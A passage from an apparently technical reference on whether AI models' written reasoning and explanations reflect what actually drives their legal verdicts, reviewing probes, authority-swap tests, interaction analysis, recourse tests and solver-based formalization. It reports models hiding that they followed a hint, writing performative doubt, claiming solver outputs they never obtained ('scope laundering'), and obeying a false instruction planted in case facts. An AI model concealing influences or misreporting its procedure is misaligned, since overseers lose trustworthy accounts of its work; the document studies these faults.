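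*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applied the lens to several models and found that the answer's probability was near chance in the early layers and often rose sharply near the last ones. The paper also tested whether the models used what the lens detected. Removing the component of the hidden state that favors the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and in up to 55% for a larger model on another task. These are the largest effects, not typical ones, but they suggest that the models use some of what the lens detects.

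Researchers can take such a reading after every sentence of the reasoning. The commitment step is the earliest sentence after which the answer decoded from the model's internal state no longer changes. For the backup question, the readings might look like this, with invented values:

| Sentence just written | Decoded answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | Yes | 0.58 |
| "Clause 7 requires destruction only on request." | Yes | 0.61 |
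| "Clause 9 limits the right to hold information to the life of the project." | No | 0.92 |
| "The project has ended." | No | 0.94 |
| "But wait, does a backup count as holding the information?" | No | 0.93 |
| "It does, so the company may not keep it." | No | 0.95 |

The sentence about clause 9 is the commitment step. The decoded answer stays the same at the question about whether a backup counts, even though that question looks like doubt.

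Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find a similar point without the logit lens. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, add a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and record the model's confidence in that answer. Their "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. In the table, this is again the sentence about clause 9, where confidence rises by 0.31. The two definitions can give different results, for example if the largest rise is for an answer that the model later drops.

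Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science. Google's gemma-4-26B typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and rechecking. To test whether this text affected the answer, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary left 61% of the answers unchanged, while changing 20% of those after it left 95% unchanged.

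Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. The term is too strong for some of that text, because changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers. The comparison also favors their conclusion, because the runs with later edits kept the earlier reasoning intact, while the runs with earlier edits had no later text in which the model could recover. The study kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly improved the answer, so its results don't cover questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

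In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also studied easier questions, using two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, small programs that predict the final answer from the model's hidden states. They also made the models answer before they finished reasoning, and had another language model judge which answer the reasoning so far pointed to. On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could identify the answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

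Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after a probe can already read its answer from inside the model. Their measure of this is 0 when the probe and a reader of the text improve at the same pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so the effect persisted on harder questions. Not every expression of doubt was performative, since backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted considerably, although not always at the same moment. By contrast, Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty.

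An explanation can be true even if the model settled on its answer before writing it. In the table above, the model settles on "no" before it writes that the project has ended, but the user had already said so in the prompt, and the model could have used that fact before stating it. We can't tell from timing alone whether a later sentence reports a reason the model had already used or one it made up. A probe has a similar limit, because it shows that the answer is readable from the hidden state but not which reason led to it.

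Customers of closed models can't run any of these internal tests. Probes and the logit lens both need the hidden states, and the logit lens also needs the table U, but the provider returns neither. Cutting off the reasoning requires the original text and a way to make the model answer from part of it, but OpenAI and Anthropic return only summaries and encrypted copies. The provider can run the tests itself, and so can a firm that hosts an open-weight model. Reading the text may also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

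### Training models to disclose influences

Ordinary training does little to make a model report what influenced it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers mostly score each response separately, while a fault like deferring to the user's opinion can be seen only by comparing responses to related prompts.

Some training may even reduce disclosure. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes the intermediate stages. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it, and it often worked out the right answer before saying it would follow the hint. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, sometimes by constructing an argument for the suggested answer and presenting it as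 its own. Dhoot and colleagues caution that these results come from one model family.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model directly to disclose what influenced its answers. The researchers insert a word or phrase into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. In one example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. The model receives a reward if its explanation mentions "secretly" when the word changed the answer, or omits the word when it made no difference, so listing every word in the question is not a good strategy. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses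 more likely.

They tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models and measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on types of question outside the training data. If insertions mattered in half the cases and both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that explanations mentioned about 83% of the insertions that mattered and 17% of those that didn't. That is a large improvement, but explanations would still omit about one in six of the insertions that mattered.

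A simpler form of training taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, with correlations similar to those from reinforcement learning, but these models still struggled to mention the insertion in their explanations.

Training on one kind of insertion mostly did not carry over to another. Training on random words made the Llama model slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions did not help it with random words. The Qwen model showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who wants a model to disclose the influence of counsel's remark would probably have to train it on remarks of that kind. The experiment provides no evidence about contract clauses.

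### What carries over to legal questions

Legal prompts often contain hints. Clients say what they hope to hear, partners mention a first impression, and colleagues paste in last year's memo. If the same system drafted that memo, the memo resembles Young's hint about an earlier conversation, which models acknowledged least. Hints from colleagues are also usually meant to help, and many of them are right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models therefore seem likely to often leave counsel's opinion unacknowledged, although the exact rates from multiple-choice exams can't be applied to contracts.

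The effect of difficulty probably carries over as well. Finding the last day for returning documents under three amendments with different notice periods requires several intermediate dates, unlike the backup question. A model is more likely to need to write those steps down, so they are more informative, but a mistake in one is also more likely to reach the answer. Difficulty also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that most of their models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. A firm that switches models therefore can't assume that the new one depends on its written steps to the same extent.

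Edited reasoning is less artificial in a system that passes text from one model to another. Jia and Mu mention retrieved documents and other models' notes as sources of mistakes that a model has to continue from. Suppose one model summarizes the non-disclosure agreement and wrongly reports that clause 9 allows backups for ten years, and a second model answers from the summary. The second model may repeat the error in its advice. Unlike a model tested with the contract in its prompt, it can't check the original wording.

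The internal measurements are harder to transfer because they work best with short answers. A researcher can track the probability of "no" from sentence to sentence, but an answer like "yes, if the other party consents in writing" has both a conclusion and a condition, and a model could settle on them at different points.

Planted hints also differ from legal authorities in that a model should ignore the hints but follow an authority such as clause 9. A model could disclose every improper influence on its answer and still cite a clause that played no part in the answer.

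## Experiments on what drives legal verdicts

A legal authority, unlike a planted hint, should affect the verdict, so the test is whether the verdict changes when the law does. Researchers have run such tests on human rights cases, non-disclosure agreements, a war crimes appeal and applications for public housing. What each result shows about the cited authority depends on which part of the problem the researchers changed.

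### Two articles, one set of facts

In the most direct test, Sadhu and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the facts of a case and asked about one legal authority, then gave the same facts and asked about another. In their example, prison staff read a detained person's private medical correspondence without consent. One question is whether these facts violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and the other is whether they violate Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. Both prompts include instructions to reason step by step, name the authority relied on and end with a verdict in a fixed form. A model that applies the two articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

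*Verdict-swap sensitivity* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when researchers replace the named authority. Sadhu and colleagues measured it on four datasets, and "authority" means something different in each. In ECHR, which contains European Court of Human Rights cases, it is a treaty article. In SCOTUS, which contains US Supreme Court opinions, it is a subject area such as criminal procedure, and the model decides whether the opinion belongs to that area. In ContractNLI, which contains non-disclosure agreements like the one in the backup case, the model decides whether the agreement contains a certain obligation, first one about giving notice of compelled disclosure and then one about solicitation.

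In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision that cites a precedent, with the precedent's holding blanked out, and must pick the right holding from five candidates. The researchers change only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe".

Most comparisons used 30 cases for each model and pair of authorities. The models named the authority they were asked about in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but their verdicts changed much less often:

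| Dataset | What the researchers replaced | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent | 0.0–21.7% |
| ECHR and SCOTUS | Treaty article or subject area | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% |

A larger model did not consistently do better. Llama-3.3-70B, five to nine times the size of the others, changed 40.0% of its verdicts on ECHR and 76.7% on SCOTUS. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed 33.3% and 70.0%, although Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from published parts and a substitute base model. With 30 cases each, most rankings of the models are unreliable. Of the 15 pairs of models, only two differed significantly on ECHR and five on SCOTUS, before correction for multiple comparisons.

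The researchers also checked whether a model named the authority again at or after its commitment step, the sentence at which the answer decoded from its internal state becomes fixed. On SCOTUS, Qwen3-14B named the authority again in every case but changed only 30.0% of its verdicts, the lowest share of any model. Legal-Δ-14B never named it again and changed 70.0%. On this evidence, an answer that repeatedly mentions clause 9 is no more likely to depend on it.

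On ECHR, no model settled on a verdict before it first named the article. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models name the article as a formality and then decide from the facts. They acknowledge that their method may explain why they found no earlier verdicts. The models usually name the article in their first sentence, and the first reading of the internal state comes at the end of that sentence, so the method could hardly detect a verdict that settled earlier.

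In a separate test, five of the models usually gave the verdict specified in a false instruction hidden in the case facts, so a proper citation does not protect against manipulation either.

### Two controls

Some verdicts might change whenever the prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. To measure this, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question without altering its meaning. Rewording changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model, while asking the same five models about Article 3 instead changed 31.0% to 58.6%. Replacing the article therefore had an effect beyond that of rewording. Still, reversing one verdict in seven after a harmless rewording is a problem, and a law firm could detect it without any legal analysis.

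In the second control, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the second article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of verdicts on ECHR and 26.7% to 43.3% on SCOTUS. On ECHR, both Qwen models changed their verdicts more often for the placeholder than for the real Article 3. The researchers meant this control to show how unstable the models are in general, but conclude that it leaves the matter unresolved.

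The placeholder is a poor measure of instability. A model that understood the placeholder had no legal force should always answer that the facts don't violate it. Half the cases in the sample involved a real violation of Article 8, so a model that made no mistakes would change its verdict in 50% of the sample. The 51.7% for Qwen3-14B could therefore be a sign of careful reading.

### What an unchanged verdict means

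The high naming rates are weak evidence of anything because each prompt supplied the authority and told the model to name one, so a model could comply by repeating part of the question. But when a company asks "May we keep the backup?", the model has to find clause 9 itself. Sadhu and colleagues say they did not study citations that a model volunteers.

The verdict changes are also hard to interpret, because replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question. In the backup example, this would be like asking whether clause 9 forbids keeping the copy, and then whether clause 7 does. A counterfactual test of clause 9 would instead keep the question the same and rewrite the clause.

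Two authorities can also rightly lead to the same verdict. If prison staff had neither read the letters nor mistreated anyone, the answer would be "no violation" under both articles. In ContractNLI, the right answers differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its verdict in 40% of cases. All the tested models changed theirs slightly more often, in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases, so these rates can't show that they neglected the obligation in the question.

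Sadhu and colleagues recognized the problem and recalculated the rates for the 12 agreements with different right answers. A perfect model would change all of those verdicts, but the tested models changed 50.0% to 66.7%. This looks like better evidence that the verdicts often didn't depend on the authority.

Ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures, however. The following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from Sadhu and colleagues. Suppose a model always attends to the authority in the question but answers correctly only with probability *a*, and its errors on the two questions are independent. Where the right answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong. The probability is

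a² + (1 − a)².

With an accuracy of 76.7%, this is 0.588 + 0.054, or about 64%. With 57.7%, it is about 51%. Those were the highest and lowest accuracies on ContractNLI, so error alone predicts rates between 51% and 64%, close to the observed range of 50.0% to 66.7%. The table applies the formula to each of the five models that Sadhu and colleagues tested on restricted samples from all three datasets:

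| Model | ContractNLI: predicted / observed | ECHR: predicted / observed | SCOTUS: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% / 67% | 80% / 48% | 72% / 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% / 67% | 72% / 52% | 61% / 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% / 50% | 57% / 53% | 87% / 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% / 64% | 50% / 21% | 61% / 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% / 67% | 56% / 43% | 72% / 67% |

The very close fit for ContractNLI may be luck, because eight changes in 12 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 90%. The formula also assumes that a model is equally accurate on both questions, and as accurate on the restricted cases as on the whole sample, but Sadhu and colleagues report accuracy only for the first question, on the original sample. The calculation therefore shows that the ContractNLI result gives no reason to think the models ignored the obligations, though it doesn't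 prove that they attended to them.

For ECHR and SCOTUS, every observed rate is below the prediction, in some cases by 30 points or more. Independent errors at the reported accuracy don't explain this. The models may have neglected the authority, for example by finding a violation whenever the treatment of the applicant sounded bad. But another explanation is possible, because when the right answers to two questions differ, a model that gives the same verdict on both has got exactly one wrong.

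Qwen3-8B kept its verdict in 51.9% of the restricted ECHR pairs. Even if every change was correct, it answered at most 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.9% on Article 8 in the original sample. It must have done worse on Article 3 or on the newly sampled cases. A model that knows Article 8 well but misunderstands Article 3 would produce this pattern while attending to both. The design counts such mistakes but can't distinguish them from ignoring an article. The difference would matter to a lawyer because a better statement of the law in the prompt might correct a misunderstanding.

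CaseHOLD avoids the main problem because the question and the right answer stay the same. Qwen3-8B chose the same holding in all 18 usable cases after the precedent was changed to "Doe v. Roe". But the surrounding excerpt was still there, and a lawyer who worked out the holding from it would also choose the same one. Sadhu and colleagues report a confidence interval of exactly zero for this result, which is a side effect of their resampling method. With no changes in 18 cases, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 19%.

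The ECHR and SCOTUS figures are a good reason to test before relying on a citation, but they don't support the stronger claim that models ignore the law they cite when deciding legal questions.

### Changing the facts or the governing law

An experimenter can keep the legal authority fixed and change a fact that matters under it. According to Sadhu and colleagues, *FACET* (Jambula, 2026) does this with US tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether the model updates the factors to which it attributes its verdict. The model updated its attributions for moderately "canonical" factors but not for highly canonical ones.

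If "canonical" means standard in legal reasoning, the result suggests that models cite the textbook factors whether or not the facts of the case still support them. A model explaining a negligence verdict might still cite the defendant's lack of care after the experimenter has changed the facts so that the defendant was careful. That would be a serious fault in an explanation, and the authority-swap test wouldn't reveal it. But Sadhu and colleagues describe FACET in a single clause and give no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

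Two experiments with model judges varied both the law and the facts. They have an unusual advantage because human judges had already decided the same cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Across four versions of the case, the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it, and the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Law students in the earlier study had decided much as GPT-4o did, while sympathy influenced the judges.

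Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Changing those facts did not affect its rulings, so on this one point its explanation matched its behavior.

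Changing the precedent is a better test of an authority's effect than replacing Article 8 with Article 3, because the question of whether the lower court's decision should stand remains the same and only the relevant law changes. However, all four versions come from one case, so repeated runs would show how consistently GPT-4o decides that appeal, but not whether it would ignore sympathy in a different case, such as one about a tenant facing eviction.

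Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 with an experiment previously run on 61 federal judges. According to the French news article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judge had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Courts in Wyoming follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while courts in South Dakota use a looser standard, which in this case pointed to the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

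*AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, which could come from guessing or from applying one state's approach in both courts. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the judges were careless, because a standard gives judges some discretion, which they may use deliberately to avoid an unfair result.

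Moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota can change the applicable law without changing the accident. GPT-5 was right every time, so its answer changed whenever the right answer did. Its answers therefore depended on the law of the court, or on something that matched it perfectly in these cases. Under the formula from the previous section, an accuracy of 100% gives a sensitivity of 100%. For o4-mini, an accuracy of 79% would give a sensitivity of only about 67% where the right answers differ, even if its answers always depended on the court's law. Some of the apparent neglect of authority in weaker models may be ordinary error.

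GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that its written reasons produced its answers. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner listed this problem first among the obstacles to replacing judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him as saying that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for a model's decisions. He also suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions. A model trained on that story might write formalist opinions even if it reached its verdicts some other way. The experiments make this less likely for precedent and sympathy in the cases tested, because the verdicts of GPT-4o and GPT-5 were also formalist when the facts and the law changed.

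### Which phrases raise the score

Phrases in a case can wrongly influence a model even when it reaches the right verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, looked for such influences by selecting ten phrases in each case and hiding them in every possible combination, which gives 1,024 versions of the case. For each version, they calculated a score for the verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to the verdict's words. They then worked out which phrases, alone or together, accounted for the score.

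Suppose a model's score for "no" on the backup question is 0 when the phrases "backup" and "the project has ended" are both hidden, 2 when only the first is visible, 0.5 when only the second is visible, and 4 when both are visible. Separately, the phrases contribute 2.5. Chen and colleagues call the remaining 1.5, which appears only when both are present, an AND interaction. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its phrases is present. Measuring OR interactions could reveal two clauses that each forbid the backup, which removing one clause at a time would miss.

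In one case used by Chen and colleagues, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing slight injuries. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave assault as the verdict on Andy. Legal experts and volunteers had marked "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" as relevant to judging Andy, and Bob's acts and their consequences as forbidden. The phrase "slightly injured" raised the score for assault by 0.47 and "bit" raised it by 0.33. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both concern Bob. By Chen and colleagues' measure, 41.5% of the total effect was reliable. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, did about as well, at 44.5%.

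The researchers tested four models in all, using 100 cases for each task, and report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict. A supervising lawyer who saw only the verdict "assault" would have no reason to suspect this.

The share of unreliable effects probably exaggerates the practical harm. It adds up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so the shovel and the death count for 1.97, even though they nearly cancel and lower the score by only 0.11. Across their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that roughly 60% or more of the effects canceled out, which they take as a sign of noise in the models. It also means a model can have a high share of unreliable effects even when the improper phrases barely change its final score.

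The paper also proves that the interactions reproduce the model's score for all 1,024 versions, but the same procedure would reproduce any table of 1,024 scores, including random ones. An exact fit therefore doesn't show that the model computes its verdict from these interactions. A better argument for the method is that a few interactions account for most of the score. If that holds, they are a useful summary of how the model responds when phrases are removed.

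The ratio can also miss a harmful bias. In another case, two men with a knife robbed Andy on his way home from work. SaulLM-7B judged the offence to be robbery when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but answered "Not mentioned" when that one word was changed to "volunteer" or "programmer". The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether this was robbery. Yet more than 80% of the effects in this case counted as reliable, about twice the share in the axe case, where the verdict was right. The example comes from a 7-billion-parameter model reading a case translated from Chinese, so it is weak evidence of how often larger models make this mistake.

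### True reasons that leave the applicant denied

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had to estimate what produced the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) removes that uncertainty by having a conventional program make the decision. The program applies fixed rules to a request and denies it, so the true reasons for the denial are known exactly. A language model then writes the explanation.

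In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. The explanation is correct and valid, and the fact it cites did bar the family. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the program will still deny it because of the home.

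Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something else. When several reasons apply, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. For the housing application, those facts are the assets and the home. If two reasons share a fact, citing that fact can be enough for both.

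The study covers seven sets of rules, three for US public benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of them, when a denial had two or more independent reasons, citing a single true reason almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed. This result counts every possible combination of facts equally, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real applicants.

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. For denials with several reasons, the models with 8 to 21 billion parameters wrote recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time. Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so 92% to 99% of the time, but their average fell to 84% when a denial had four or more reasons. All 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 percentage points when asked to name every rule behind the denial.

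Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't reliably identify bad explanations. Each check was measured by how often it scored a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation, meaning one that would work if acted on, above a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would do so half the time, and checks on whether the cited reasons were correct did so about 49% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, managed 62% when asked whether the reasons were true and 97% when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A firm that uses a language model to review explanations might get much better reviews by asking it whether acting on them would work.

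A recourse-valid explanation has to mention the right facts, but it can still suggest the wrong change to them. Arunkumar asked three smaller open models to tell applicants exactly what to change, then ran the program with those changes. The applicants' requests succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the explanations were recourse-valid.

Models also did worse when they had to explain a decision without seeing the rules. When Gemma-4-31B received only the request and the outcome, its rate fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Many organizations could create this situation by adding a chatbot to an older decision system. The chatbot can give a plausible reason for a denial, but it has to guess which rules the older system applied.

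None of the models made the decisions, so the study doesn't test whether a model explains its own verdicts faithfully. But it does show the practical problem with citing only one of several sufficient reasons. The backup case also has more than one sufficient reason once the other party has asked for the copy's destruction. An answer that cites only clause 9 might lead the company to negotiate a project extension, but clause 7 would still require it to delete the copy.

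### What each design can detect

The experiments differ in the faults they could reveal and in what they leave unexplained:

| Design | What changes | Fault it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority swap (Sadhu and colleagues) | The authority in the question | The same verdict where the law requires different ones | Whether the model neglected the authority or misapplied it |
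| FACET | Facts of a tort case | Factors that stay in the explanation after their basis has gone | Whether the listed factors produced the verdict |
| Model judges (Posner and Saran) | Precedent, the court's law, sympathy | Verdicts that respond to sympathy or fail to follow the law | Whether the written opinion gives the real reasons |
| Interaction analysis (Chen and colleagues) | Visible phrases, in all combinations | Improper influences behind a correct verdict | Whether the measured effects matter once they cancel |
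| Recourse test (Arunkumar) | Facts cited in the explanation of a denial | True but incomplete reasons | Anything about verdicts the model reaches itself |

Most of these tests need only the model's answers, so a customer can run them on a closed commercial system. Interaction analysis also needs the probabilities of particular words and control over how the model receives its input, so in practice it requires an open-weight model.

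The model-judge design is the most useful starting point for the company with 400 non-disclosure agreements, because it changes the law and keeps the question the same. The company could take agreements in which clause 9 forbids backups, rewrite the clause to allow them, and ask the same question. It could also make the reverse change in agreements that allow backups. Lawyers would first have to confirm that each edit changes the correct answer and that no other clause decides the matter. The company should also rerun the questions on the unedited agreements for comparison.

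Researchers would then have to read the explanations as well as count the verdicts. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes" and the explanation now cites the rewritten time limit, that is good evidence that clause 9 contributed to both answers. If the answer stays "no" and the explanation still quotes the old limit, the system has misread the edited text or answered from a template. If the explanation quotes the new wording correctly but the answer is still "no", the stated rule didn't determine the answer.

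With only the 12 ContractNLI agreements whose right answers differed, the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a system that usually follows the clause from one that follows it half the time. About 100 edited agreements would reduce the margin to 10 points or less, and a company that has 400 agreements could easily edit that many.

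## Translating legal text into logic for a solver

Developers can build a system so that its recorded steps are the ones that compute the answer. A language model translates the legal text into formal logic or code, which is called autoformalization, and a solver or an ordinary program works out the conclusion. The log of applied rules is a faithful record of the steps after the translation, because the program reached its answer by applying those rules. Programmers did such translations by hand long before language models. Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and Merigoux and colleagues published Catala, a programming language for law, in 2021.

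### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

A solver determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, so it can test whether a conclusion follows from a contract. The contract text is the premise, and the proposed conclusion is the hypothesis. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if the premise and the negation of the hypothesis can't both be true. It *contradicts* the hypothesis if the premise and the hypothesis can't both be true. Otherwise, the hypothesis is *neutral*.

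To apply this to clause 7, let "request" mean that the other party has asked for its information back, "electronic" that the backup counts as information held electronically, and "keep" that the company may keep the backup. The clause then becomes:

if request and electronic, then not keep

The hypothesis is "not keep", so the solver checks whether the premises can be true together with its negation, "keep".

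| Premises | Can "keep" also be true? | Can "not keep" also be true? | Result for "not keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 7 | Yes, if nobody made a request | Yes | Neutral |
| Clause 7, request | Yes, if the backup isn't electronic information | Yes | Neutral |
| Clause 7, electronic | Yes, if nobody made a request | Yes | Neutral |
| Clause 7, request, electronic | No | Yes | Entailed |

The conclusion follows only when someone adds both missing premises. One premise, that a request was made, is a fact someone can look up. The other, that a backup is electronic information, is an interpretation, though one so obvious that a lawyer might not notice making it. The formula also contains an interpretation, because Clause 7 requires the recipient to confirm the destruction of electronic copies and the formula turns this into a ban on keeping them. The solver can't check that interpretation because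 it receives only the formula.

Nobody made a request in the original dispute, so the answer has to come from clause 9, translated as "if the project is over, then not keep". Adding the premise "the project is over" gives the conclusion "not keep". But a translator might also read clause 7 as permission to keep electronic copies until a request arrives, and add "if no request, then keep". The premises then can't all be true, and under the definitions above they entail both "keep" and "not keep". A well-designed system therefore checks whether the premises can all be true before it tests any conclusion.

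The lawyer's argument that clause 7 displaces clause 9 is also awkward to express in standard logic. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the translator can't simply add clause 7 as an exception. Someone has to decide that clause 7 prevails and rewrite the formula for clause 9.

### ContractNLI under a strict standard

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied these definitions to ContractNLI, the non-disclosure agreements that Sadhu and colleagues used in their authority swap. The original labels reflect how a reader would interpret each agreement. Under strict entailment, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to neutral. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This doesn't entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement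 might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

This standard is hard to apply consistently. In another example, a clause much like clause 7 requires the recipient to return tangible information and confirm the destruction of electronic information. Wang and colleagues say the clause contradicts the hypothesis that the recipient may retain some information afterwards. But they seem to assume that a duty to confirm destruction is a duty to destroy, and that all the information is tangible or electronic, which leaves out what an employee remembers.

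The two annotators agreed on 81.0% of labels. Their kappa was 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases. Because trained people disagreed on nearly one label in five, a difference of a few points between two systems' scores means little.

The paper's counts also conflict. It reports relabeling 400 examples, but its label totals add up to 500. The researchers then added variants that supply missing assumptions, bringing the final dataset to 610. The 400 is probably the mistake, because the 500 is consistent with the 48% share the paper gives for the most common label. The 500 include 295 neutral examples, which would be 48% of 610 if none of the variants were neutral.

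Wang and colleagues tested five models in four ways. The model answered directly, answered directly from the longer prompt used for formalization, reasoned over the formulas itself, or wrote formulas for Z3, a widely used solver:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, longer prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
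| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The paper's conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy holds for only some of the models. Claude, Qwen and Llama were more accurate when they reasoned over formulas than when they answered directly, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS were less accurate. Using the solver was more accurate than answering directly only with Claude.

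Some of the solver's errors were programming failures. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's outputs and 28.7% of Llama's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's. DeepSeek's score of 45.3% appears to include unusable outputs as wrong answers. Leaving them out would raise it to about 59%, still below the model's score for direct answers.

Claude's results are uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The paper reports 74.5% accuracy for Claude with Z3, but its breakdown of errors by type adds up to only 12.0%, which would mean 88% accuracy. The same breakdown implies about 80% accuracy for Claude reasoning over the formulas. The solver may therefore have been Claude's best method, but the reported figures are too inconsistent to confirm this.

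All five models most often erred by calling a neutral hypothesis entailed when they answered directly, and by calling an entailed hypothesis neutral when they used Z3. A model answering directly can use the premise that a backup is electronic information without stating it, but a solver returns "neutral" if the translation leaves that premise out.

### Solver results without a solver

When the models reasoned over the formulas themselves, the researchers prompted them to classify each hypothesis by running the solver. The models often reported "entailment" or "contradiction", but the code returned "neutral" when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, in which a model reasons informally and presents the result as the output of a formal procedure. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when invalid inputs were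 excluded.

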